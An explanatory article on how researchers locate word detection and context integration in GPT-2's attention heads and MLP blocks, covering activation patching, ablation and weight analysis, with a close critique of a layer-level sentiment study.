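# Locating the attention heads and MLP blocks that detect words and integrate context in transformers

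## What transformer components do and what it means to locate a function

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To predict well, the model has to detect which words the text contains and interpret them in context. For example, "The film was good" is praise, but adding "not" before "good" makes it criticism. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. One of its open questions is which parts of a transformer do each of these jobs.

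Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, the smallest of four models that OpenAI described in 2019. It is weak by present standards, but researchers can test every part of it in turn. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that such exhaustive testing takes too much computation on the largest models, which is why studies of single components so often use small ones.

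### From words to a running sum

GPT-2 takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, built with byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent strings whole and leaves rare ones in pieces. The words in "The film was not good" are all common, so each becomes one token. Each token has a learned vector of 768 numbers, called its embedding, and the model adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text.

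That sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position. Every later component reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the vector at "good" is the original embedding of "good" plus the outputs of all earlier components at that position. Because components only add to the vector and never overwrite it, a component can cancel earlier information only by adding its negative.

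Later heads can recover information many layers after an earlier component wrote it, as *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes. This matters for locating a function because the layer where a fact about a word enters the residual stream can be far from the layer where that fact affects the output.

### Attention heads and MLP blocks

Each layer of GPT-2 runs a set of attention heads side by side and then one MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the layer). An attention head moves information to the current position from the positions before it, or from the current position itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a head's output at position i as

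output(i) = Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W_OV, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here x(j) is the residual vector at position j, a(i,j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W_OV is a matrix that determines what the head copies. The shares add up to 1, and another matrix, W_QK, determines them by scoring the vector at i against the vector at each j. Where a head attends and what it copies therefore depend on different weights and can be studied separately. If a head at "good" puts 0.8 of its attention on "not", most of what it adds to the vector at "good" is a transformed copy of the vector at "not".

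The condition j ≤ i makes the model "decoder-only", so information flows only from left to right. The vector at "not" therefore cannot contain information about "good", which comes later. GPT-2 can first combine the two words at the position of "good", or it can do so at a later position if the text continues.

An MLP block works on one position at a time, so its only input at "good" is the residual vector there. It compares that vector with a stored pattern for each of its neurons, passes each match score through a non-linear function, and adds up the neurons' output vectors, each scaled by how strongly that neuron responded.

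Only attention moves information between positions, so every effect of context in GPT-2 has to begin with an attention head. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one. MLP blocks can still help process context after attention has moved it. Once a head has added information about "not" to the vector at "good", a later MLP neuron can respond to the combination, and perhaps to neither word alone.

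After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the final vector is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split each logit into the direct contributions of individual heads and MLP blocks. The split is exact only if one treats the rescaling step before the unembedding as constant.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block of 3,072 neurons (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026), for a total of 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 36,864 MLP neurons. Locating functions at the component level means finding which of these 156 heads and blocks recognise words and which fit them to their context. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, studied this question for sentiment at the level of whole layers.

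### Two working definitions

Lexical detection is computation whose result depends on which word is present, not on the words around it. To test for this, a researcher can swap "good" for "awful" in sentences about films, meals and hotels, some of them negated. A component that only detects the word should respond to the swap in the same way every time. Hatua uses this criterion and calls it "context independence".

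Contextual integration is computation that changes how a word is represented or used because of the other words in the text. To test a component for it, a researcher can keep a word such as "good" fixed and vary the text before it. If the component's contribution at "good", or its use of "good" later in the text, changes to match, that is evidence of contextual integration.

Word detection and context integration are easy to confuse with a word like "not". A component that responds to "not" in every sentence is detecting a word, even though the function of "not" is to modify other words. If replacing "not" with "very" before "good" changes a component's activity, that is weak evidence of integration unless the change in activity also alters how "good" affects the model's output.

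The two definitions overlap, most clearly when a rare word is split into several tokens. The model can then recognise the word at its last token only by using attention to bring in information from the earlier ones. Researchers call this process of building a word from its pieces detokenization. It counts as lexical detection because it identifies a single word, but also as integration because it combines information from several tokens.

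Fixed phrases and idioms can need the same mechanism as negation, even though a dictionary would list each as a single item. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize".

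Some words have no fixed positive or negative value to detect. Hatua's examples include "great", which is praise in "great movie" but a complaint in "oh great, it's raining", and "terrifying", which is praise for a horror film but rarely for anything else. For such words, an early component may detect the spelling or a typical meaning, but the word's meaning in the sentence depends on context from the start.

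First-layer heads can track context as well as individual words. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) catalogues the heads of GPT-2 small by the kinds of input that their outputs track. In the first layer, the top six features of one head are all variants of the word "of", while another head tracks long-range context such as headlines and sequential lists. The two definitions are therefore best applied to measured effects, one component and one set of words at a time, rather than based on a component's depth in the network.

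### Circuits, nodes and edges

Researchers usually state the result of such a search as a circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the terms of its computation, such as heads, neurons and embeddings, and the edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. Their own case was the completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", which they traced to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. (Researchers also speak of the "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" inside a single head. That is a narrower use of the word, and it refers to the two matrices above.)

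The analyst chooses what counts as a node, which can be a head, a head at one token position, or a single neuron. Every component reads the sum of everything written before it, so a great many edges exist in principle. Proposing a circuit means claiming that few of them matter for the behaviour. Locating negation in this sense would mean naming the component that detects "not", the component that combines it with "good", and the connection between them.

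### Activation patching

The standard test for a node is activation patching, which copies one internal value from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, and the researcher saves the activations.
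2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a matched prompt that lacks the key information, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with its saved clean value. Everything after that point recomputes as usual.

The measure is often a logit difference (LD), the score for one candidate next token minus the score for another. The result is the fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch recovers:

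recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean output in full.

In an invented example, the clean prompt is "The film was not good. It was" and the corrupted prompt is "The film was very good. It was". Both have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. The measure is the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "great", which is +2 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a gap of 5. The researcher patches one head's output at the position of "good" from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the measure rises from −3 to −1. The recovery is (−1 + 3) / 5, or 0.4. If the measure had dropped to −3.5 instead, the recovery would be −0.1, meaning that the head's output pushes the model away from the clean answer. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2.

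The score of 0.4 shows that this head's output at "good" carries information that differs between the "not" and "very" prompts and affects the choice of next word. Patching only traces the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, so it can't reveal components that treat both prompts alike. A component that recognises "good" would score close to zero here, even if it were vital. To find it, the researcher would swap "good" for "bad" and keep "not" unchanged. The choice of corruption determines which function the experiment can locate, so separating the two functions requires both swaps.

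Results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Some studies add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of swapping them for other words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and found that the peak effect in the MLP blocks was two to five times higher with noise. They recommend word swaps because noise can push the network into states that ordinary text never produces. The choice of measure also affects the results. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the token's starting probability, so they trust the logit difference most.

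A high recovery also doesn't show where the model computed something. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, patching the neuron alone restores "Prize" completely, because the neuron's clean value already includes the work of the head before it. Late components can score well simply by carrying a finished result. (Path patching, which limits the replacement to one chosen route between components, helps to tell these cases apart.)

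Comparing patches at different token positions also helps somewhat in locating a function. In the film example, the prompts differ at first only in the vector at "not", so restoring that vector before the first layer restores everything. In later layers, after heads have copied the information onward, patching at "not" should recover less, and patching at "good" and later positions should recover more. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes a similar comparison at every layer, patching the corrupted positions in one run and the remaining positions in another.

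### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Ablation removes a component's contribution from an otherwise clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other input, which amounts to activation patching in reverse.

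Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as a baseline. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results. Mean ablation keeps whatever all the reference texts have in common, so averaging a head's output over sentences that all contain "not" may well preserve the negation signal. Wang and colleagues avoided the equivalent mistake by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice.

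The two tests can disagree about the same component, and Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why. Suppose a neuron responds only when a head supplies "not" *and* the embedding supplies "good", and the corrupted prompt is "The film was very long". Patching in the head's clean output doesn't activate the neuron, because "good" is still missing, but ablating the head in the clean run breaks the behaviour. Suppose instead that two heads each supply "not" and *either* is enough. Ablating one of them changes nothing, while patching in either one restores the output.

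GPT-2 has such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, backup heads took over. The compensation tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which it made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An important head can therefore look minor under ablation, though ablating it will usually still have a visible effect.

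## Evidence from whole layers

The simplest map of a model treats each layer as a single unit, although a layer of GPT-2 small contains 13 components. An influential early map of this kind describes BERT, a 2018 Google model in which every position can attend to the words on both sides of it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze the model and trained classifiers on its vectors to label eight kinds of linguistic structure, including parts of speech, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Each classifier received only the vectors for the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

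They measured depth in two ways. In one, a classifier read a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights, so a large weight marked a useful layer. In the other, they trained a separate classifier on layers 0 to ℓ for every ℓ and recorded how much each new layer added:

gain(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1

Both measures put parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Information about syntax tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole network. The two measures gave different absolute depths. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the largest weights fell on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a classifier can guess from shallow statistics.

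Individual sentences often departed from the average order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", classifiers on the early layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the classifiers had identified "Toronto" as the thing "smoked". Context seems to have overridden the word's typical meaning here, but Tenney and colleagues warn that finding information at some depth with a classifier doesn't show how the model uses it.

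### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers in all four sizes of GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They compared each model's predictions before and after the change on a million tokens of ordinary text. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, and both changes did little harm in the middle layers. Deleting the first layer ruined the model's predictions, spreading its probability over a great many possible next tokens.

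From this and other measurements, they proposed four stages. The model first combines nearby tokens into words and names (detokenization), then builds features that depend on context. From about halfway through the layers, it converts those features into predictions, and the last layers remove candidates that add noise. They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and the stages as averages over many kinds of token.

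Heads in the early layers give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do, and Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that the first stage already integrates local context. Their first two stages therefore don't correspond simply to word detection and contextual integration. "Not good" spans two tokens, so on their account GPT-2 could combine the words very early. Deleting a layer can't separate the two functions either, because it removes whatever the layer does for every word and every context at once. A layer may also look dispensable only because others duplicate its work.

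### Hatua's experiments on sentiment

Separating word detection from context integration requires controlled pairs of sentences, which Hatua used in the sentiment study of December 2025. Hatua studied GPT-2 small, described as having 117 million parameters, with no further training. Since GPT-2 doesn't label sentiment, Hatua trained a linear probe on the final layer's vectors, and it classified 95 per cent of held-out examples correctly. Hatua measured the effect of a patch as the change in the probe's probability. This measure doesn't take GPT-2's next-word prediction into account, so a patch could in principle change the probe's output without changing what the model would write.

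To test for lexical detection, Hatua paired a sentence containing a positive word with one containing a negative counterpart and patched the activation at that word's position, one layer at a time. The effect was strongest in layers 0 to 3 and peaked at layer 0. In 2,000 pairs, patches at sentiment words had larger effects than patches at other words in the same sentence (mean "specificity score" 0.147). The effects varied little between contexts in the early layers (mean variability 0.038) and much more in layers 4 to 11 (0.356). Hatua concludes that the early layers detect sentiment words almost independently of context.

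The description of the data makes this hard to check. Hatua lists 1,000 lexical test cases but sorts them into six kinds of contextual change, such as adding "not" to "The movie was good". These changes don't match an experiment that swaps one sentiment word for another.

The low variability is also weaker evidence of word detection than it seems, because the probe measures each patch after the rest of the network has run. If layer 0 detects "good" identically in every sentence, replacing "good" with "bad" at that layer should make "The film was good" look more negative to the probe and "The film was not good" look more positive, because later layers still apply the negation. A pure word detector's effects would therefore vary a great deal across contexts. The measured variability was only 0.038, probably because few test contexts reversed the word's effect, the probe largely missed those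 reversals, or Hatua recorded the size of each effect without its direction.

To study contextual integration, Hatua built 8,000 pairs and expected the effects to peak in layers 4 to 8. Instead, eight conditions peaked at layer 11 and the others at layers 0 to 2. Summed over all conditions, layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46 per cent of the effects, layers 4 to 7 for 39 per cent, and layers 0 to 3 for 15 per cent. Total importance rose steadily with depth, from 828.7 at layer 0 to 5,537.1 at the top layer. Layers 9, 10 and 11 were the three most important for 13 of 15 phenomena, which Hatua takes as evidence that a single late mechanism handles nearly every kind of context. The clear exception was domain context, as when "haunting" describes a horror film or a romantic comedy, which peaked at layer 2, followed by layers 3 and 4.

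An even spread would give each group of four layers 33 per cent. The late layers carry about 1.4 times that share, and the middle layers also exceed it. Whether this counts as concentrated or distributed is partly a matter of wording, and Hatua's wording varies. The paper first defines the "distributed processing" hypothesis as concentration in specific layers, later defines it as a spread across layers, and rejects it. Another published abstract of the study calls the late layers a "distributed semantic hub".

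Some of the counts also conflict. Hatua defines 14 conditions but reports results for 15, and gives the eight that peak at layer 11 as both 57 per cent and 53 per cent of the total. This is probably because "conditional vs actual" appears in both the early and the late group. Eight conditions are 57 per cent of the total if it is counted once and 53 per cent if it is counted twice.

A more serious conflict concerns the claim of a single mechanism. If six or seven conditions peak somewhere in layers 0 to 2, each must have at least one of those layers in its top three. Yet 13 of the 15 conditions supposedly have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three. Both statements can be true only if Hatua ranked the layers by two different measures, and the paper describes just one.

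### Conditions that change the sentiment word

By the definitions used so far, testing contextual integration means keeping the word fixed and changing its surroundings, but half of Hatua's 14 conditions change the sentiment word itself.

| Condition | Example of the change | Sentiment word changes? | Reported peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | incredible → abysmal | yes | 11 |
| Medium intensity | fine → bad | yes | 11 |
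| Intensified swap | utterly wonderful → utterly awful | yes | 11 |
| Sarcasm | Perfect, amazing weather → Perfect, decent weather | yes | 11 |
| Complex double negation | wasn't bad, actually decent → wasn't good, actually disappointing | yes | 1 |
| Scale variation | pleasant → horrible | yes | 0 |
| Comparative context | better, quite satisfying → worse, quite mediocre | yes | 0 |
| Simple negation | nice → not nice | no | 11 |
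| Intensified negation | was quite outstanding → wasn't quite outstanding | no | 11 |
| Multiple intensifiers | utterly very adequate → just adequate | no | 11 |
| Conditional vs actual | would have been outstanding → was outstanding | no | 1 and 11 |
| Intensity flip | extremely spectacular → only slightly spectacular | no | 1 |
| Intensity variation | incredibly pleasant → a bit pleasant | no | 2 |
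| Domain context | horror movie was haunting → romantic comedy was haunting | no | 2 |

Replacing "incredible" with "abysmal" is a word swap, the same manipulation as in the lexical experiment, but its effect peaks at layer 11 here instead of layer 0. The model processes the sentence the same way in either experiment, so the difference must come from how Hatua patched or measured. The sarcasm condition also changes a word rather than the presence of sarcasm, since it replaces "amazing" with "decent" but keeps the sarcastic opening, "Perfect".

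The late-layer result doesn't hold even when the word swaps are excluded. Of the seven conditions that keep the sentiment word, three peak at layer 11, three peak at layers 1 or 2, and Hatua lists one in both places. The conditions that change the word split similarly, four to three. Peak layer in this experiment therefore doesn't distinguish contextual integration from word detection. Even in the domain result, layer 2 might combine "horror" with "haunting", or the probe might only be responding to the emotional associations of "horror" and "romantic".

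### How the choice of patch shapes the result

The two peaks probably differ because of the position at which Hatua patched. The argument depends on which of several operations "patching a layer" refers to.

Researchers can replace the whole residual stream after a given layer, at every token position, with its values from a clean run. All later computation depends only on those vectors, so the model must then produce its clean output, whichever layer they choose. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, reports that patching the full residual stream recovered about 100 per cent of the effect at every layer. The paper describes this as consistent with a highly distributed representation, but the result would be the same if a single layer had performed all the relevant computation.

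As in the film example, the effect of patching a single position tends to fall with depth at the changed word and to rise with depth at the position where the model or probe reads out its answer. The TabPFN study patched attention outputs only at the block for the label, the value that the model has to predict. Recovery rose from near zero in the early layers to about 100 per cent at layer 17.

Hatua's lexical experiment patched the position of the sentiment word, and the effect peaked at layer 0. In the contextual experiment, importance rose steadily towards the layer that the probe reads. We would expect both profiles from the choice of position alone, wherever GPT-2 detects the word or integrates the context. This would also explain why negation, sarcasm and plain word swaps all had the same top layers. This explanation is an inference, because Hatua doesn't specify the patch site or the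 token position for the contextual experiment.

Hatua may instead have replaced only what each layer adds to the residual stream. This would be a better test of what the layer itself contributes, since it leaves the output of earlier layers unchanged. But it could still favour late layers. In all 11 models that Lad and colleagues measured, the vectors that the MLP blocks wrote grew with depth and were largest in the final layers. Replacing a larger vector just before the read-out can change the probe's output more, even if the layer has only amplified a signal that was already there.

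Adding a negation also misaligns the sentences. "The food was not nice" has one more token than "The food was nice", so patching position by position would pair "not" in the longer sentence with "nice" in the shorter one. Replacing "not" with "very" instead of removing it, as in the earlier film example, avoids this problem. Hatua does not report a method for aligning the sentences.

A normalised score can expose some errors of this sort. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patches in one model, StableLM-2, seemed to recover more than the full effect at every layer, an impossible result that revealed a mistake. That model's code stores its layers under a different name, so the patching program had picked up the wrong activations, which carried nearly final information at every depth. Hatua reports raw importance totals with no upper limit, so a reader can't run the same check.

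### A different split in newer models

Venkatesh (2026) found another division by depth in three newer models, Llama-3.2-1B and two Qwen2.5 models, in *Negative Before Positive*. Venkatesh patched each model's residual stream, using 100 prompt pairs for good news and 100 for bad news. In the clean prompt, the speaker "got accepted" or "got rejected". The corrupted prompt for both kinds of news was a neutral sentence such as "I just received an email about my PhD program today". Venkatesh scored each patch by how far it moved the next-token probabilities towards words like "congratulations" and away from words like "sorry".

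Bad news peaked at 14 to 27 per cent of the models' depth and good news at 53 to 66 per cent. Venkatesh suggests that a shallow detector is enough for distinctive words such as "rejected", while a warm response needs a richer representation of the context. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, because "accepted" and "rejected" are both single words in identical surroundings. The good and bad news share a topic, so the models can't be reacting to the topic alone, though they could be reacting only to the word.

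The peaks may also come from the method. Venkatesh describes replacing the residual stream at a layer but doesn't say at which token positions. Replacing it at every position would give the same result at every layer. Venkatesh defines a peak as the layer with the maximum change in score, and bad news lowers the score. If the patches covered only the last position and "maximum" keeps the sign, the peak for bad news would be the layer where the patch lowers the score least, which is likely to be an early layer that the information hasn't yet reached. Until someone rules this out, the split between good and bad news is weak evidence about where models detect words.

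### What a sound layer result leaves open

Suppose a researcher fixed all of these problems, used aligned pairs that keep the sentiment word unchanged, and found a sharp rise in recovery between layers 8 and 9. That would still leave 13 candidates in layer 9. Measuring whole layers could also hide some of the most interesting candidates, because a layer's effect combines contributions that may oppose each other. If one head raises the logit difference by 2 and another lowers it by 1.8, the layer adds only 0.2 and looks unimportant, even though both heads might be essential to how the model handles negation.

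As with single components, the rise wouldn't show whether layer 9 combined "not" with "good" or only copied a finished result from another position. Comparing several positions helps here too. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches the key words of an instruction separately from the last token before the answer, and looks for the layer where the effect changes abruptly. An abrupt change is more informative than a peak because it marks where information starts or stops mattering at a given position, though it doesn't identify the component that moved the information.

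Tracing the information to its source is even harder. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that activation patching finds where information takes effect during a run, which may be where the model routes or collects it rather than where it originates. The study looks for the source by exchanging weights between two related models. In the sentiment case, a late layer could matter because it reads a negated representation of "good" that an early head built, but the layer profile would attribute the effect to the late layer.

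Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, as a coarse step, then single components, and finally the paths between them. Hatua stopped after the coarse step and proposes a finer analysis to find "the precise attention heads and MLP blocks responsible for lexical detection and contextual integration". Some of this finer analysis exists for GPT-2 small, including an earlier circuit for sentiment and a head-level study, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, that locates negation in different layers from those Hatua identified.

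## Evidence from weights and recorded activations

Researchers can narrow down the candidates within a layer without intervening in the model, by studying its weights, which are the same for every input, or by recording its activations on ordinary text. Weight analysis has gone furthest in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where each head's input is only a token's embedding plus its position embedding.

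### Reading a head from its weights

If we set position aside, two tables covering every pair of tokens in the vocabulary describe a first-layer head. Elhage and colleagues write them as

attention table = W_Eᵀ · W_QK · W_E

output table = W_U · W_OV · W_E

where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. In the attention table, the entry for "good" and "not" is the score that a head at "good" gives to an earlier "not". In the output table, the entry for "not" and "bad" is the amount by which full attention to "not" raises the logit of "bad". Each table has some 2.5 billion entries, so researchers search for the largest ones.

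Elhage and colleagues read such tables for small models that have attention heads but no MLP blocks. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads seemed mainly to copy, raising the score of whichever token they attended to. Some of this copying helps the model complete split words. A tokeniser may keep "Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. A head at "R" can then attend to an earlier, whole "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

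The tables also show errors that a head can't avoid. The vector a head copies from a token doesn't depend on the position that receives it, so a head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

The same limit applies to negation. When a first-layer head attends to "not", the vector it adds at "good" has the same direction as the one it adds at "bad", and only the length can differ. The head can mark either word as negated, but it can't by itself make "good" more negative and "bad" more positive. Two heads could do this together if one attended to "not" only from positive words and the other only from negative words. Otherwise, the reversal needs a component that responds to the word and the negation mark together, such as an MLP neuron. This inference from the architecture suggests that negation involves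 at least two components.

### How heads combine

Heads in later layers can read the output of earlier heads, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. An earlier head can change the later head's queries or keys, which determine where it attends, or its values, which determine what it copies. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates this with the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C.

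1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" at C attends to the B before it and adds information about B to the vector at C.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B looks for a position that follows an earlier B. The information added in step 1 makes the vector at C match, so the head attends to C.
3. The induction head copies C and raises its score as the next token.

The first head changes the second head's keys, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes this as K-composition. It is also a simple case of contextual integration, since the prediction after the second B depends on which token followed the first B.

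An induction head's attention pattern is only half of its mechanism. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training examples that promote induction, using one score for the whole head and another for only where the head attended. The attention-only score performed worse, which suggests that the output-value side matters too. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined both sides in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text. First-layer heads record each token's neighbours, induction heads use those records to find a matching position, and their output-value matrices raise the logit of the token at that position. The study's ablation experiments supported this account.

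For a model the size of GPT-2 small, researchers need a way to rank thousands of possible connections. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score:

composition score = ‖W₂ · W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖)

Here W₁ is the earlier head's output-value matrix, W₂ is the later head's query-key or output-value matrix, and ‖ ‖ measures a matrix's overall size. The score is high when the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few directions with large weights can dominate the score. Their alternative measures only how much the two sets of directions overlap, regardless of the size of the weights, and ranges from 0 to 64 for GPT-2 small.

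With this measure, Yamagiwa and colleagues recovered strong links from previous-token heads in layers 4 and 5 to known induction heads, using weights alone. They also recovered links in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for "Mary" and "John". The old and new scores agreed well across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but the correlations were only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either score. Since a wiring diagram shows only the highest-scoring pairs, the choice of score largely determines which connections appear in it. Yamagiwa and colleagues could tell which diagram was better because earlier experiments had identified many of the heads, but no such reference list exists for negation.

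Weights can at least rule out some heads as induction heads. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) measures how strongly a head's attention depends on the model's position encoding. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the ten strongest induction heads always fell in the lowest 7 to 30 per cent on this measure. Many other heads did too, so the study treats a low value as necessary for induction but not sufficient.

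A list of attention heads and their functions applies to only one stage of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed the OLMoE model through training and found that its two strongest early induction heads later lost the induction pattern almost entirely, with their selectivity scores falling from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

### Joining the pieces of a word

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used GPT-2's first-layer weights to ask which heads could join split words. They showed that the attention score a head at position i gives to position j is the sum of six terms:

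score(i,j) = (e_i·W·e_j + p_i·W·p_j + p_i·W·e_j + e_i·W·p_j) / (σ_i·σ_j) + (b·e_j + b·p_j) / σ_j

Here e is a token's embedding, p is its position vector, W is the head's query-key matrix, and b comes from the head's bias weights. The σ values come from layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position before it reaches the head. The first term measures the affinity between the two tokens, regardless of their positions.

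To test this term, Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and ranked the whole vocabulary by affinity with it. In head 7 (counting from 0), the top two tokens were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "tarian", the top token in head 4 was "Liber". The terms that depend only on position are higher for nearby tokens, so these heads tend to attend to tokens that are both related and close.

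They then scored each head by how well its affinities picked out the tokens that often come before the current one in web text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Heads 7, 11 and 6 scored highest, at 0.88, 0.81 and 0.79. Head 1 scored only 0.40, because it strongly favours earlier copies of the current token, and words seldom contain the same token twice.

These scores identify candidate heads for detokenization, but they don't separate it from other uses of nearby context. Kamoda and colleagues counted all pairs of adjacent tokens, whether or not they belonged to the same word. Head 7 also links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", and the same mechanism could link "good" to "not". The ranking doesn't measure how much attention a head gives on real text, though head 7's recorded attention did match the predicted preference for nearby tokens.

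Kamoda and colleagues also note that a word of one token needs no joining, so something must switch the mechanism off for such words, and their analysis doesn't locate that switch. Nor do they trace what happens after the head has moved the information. (Later sections cover interventions that test this.)

### Neurons for words and phrases

Once a head has brought "sap" to the position of "iens", an MLP neuron could respond to the combination. Geva and colleagues (2021) described MLP blocks as key-value memories, where each neuron's key is its stored pattern and its value is its output vector. They checked which texts activated each key most and found mostly shallow patterns, such as shared final words, in lower layers and more topical patterns in upper layers.

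Researchers later recorded neurons that fit the first half of this picture. In 2023, Voita and colleagues reported neurons in early layers of Meta's OPT models that respond to particular tokens or short sequences. That year, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on individual neurons to distinguish token sequences, and found the "compound word neurons" that Kamoda and colleagues cite. An earlier study in this line of work found a neuron for "Libertarian", which that model's tokeniser splits into "Libert" and "arian".

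A neuron that responds to an exact phrase both detects words and integrates context, as detokenization does in general. A neuron for "not good" would work the same way, so finding one wouldn't show whether the model has a general rule for negation. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the neuron also responds to "not enjoyable" and "never good", and whether it stays inactive when "not" applies to a different word.

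Recorded activations depend heavily on which texts researchers search. If a collection contains "good" mostly in film reviews, a neuron for films and a neuron for praise may have nearly the same top examples. Reading weights avoids some of this risk.

### First-layer neurons that respond to context

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) uses the weights of GPT-2 small to find first-layer neurons that depend on the wider text. The method starts from six heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) whose attention spreads widely over earlier tokens and depends only weakly on what those tokens are. In these heads, the sum of the unnormalised attention scores stays fairly stable across texts, so Gibson measured it on one "calibration text" and then treated it as a constant.

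With that total fixed, the heads' combined effect on a neuron is approximately a weighted sum:

effect on neuron = Σ (weight for position i) · (contribution of the token at i)

Gibson could calculate each token's contribution from the weights, and so rank the whole vocabulary for every neuron without searching a large set of texts. For neuron 704, the largest positive contributions came from tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC", and the largest negative ones from "favor", "center" and "Texas". The neuron responds to Commonwealth English, although it wasn't active on the calibration text. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code.

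Gibson tested the approximation on 1,000 web texts. Its median correlation with the heads' true contribution was 0.95, and it missed about 14 per cent of the variance. It works less well on texts with unusual numbers of very common words. It consistently underestimated the effect on the religion neuron for the Bible.

In these tests, the current token was always "the", and only the surrounding text changed. First-layer neurons responded differently as the context changed, so they pass the first part of the test for contextual integration given in the working definitions. Gibson didn't test whether the neurons then affect the model's predictions.

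The result weakens the assumption that early components only detect words. A layer 0 peak like the one Hatua reported could partly reflect these neurons, because patching the whole layer also replaces their output. Word detection at layer 0 may not need a head or an MLP block, because "good" is a single token and its embedding identifies it before the first component runs.

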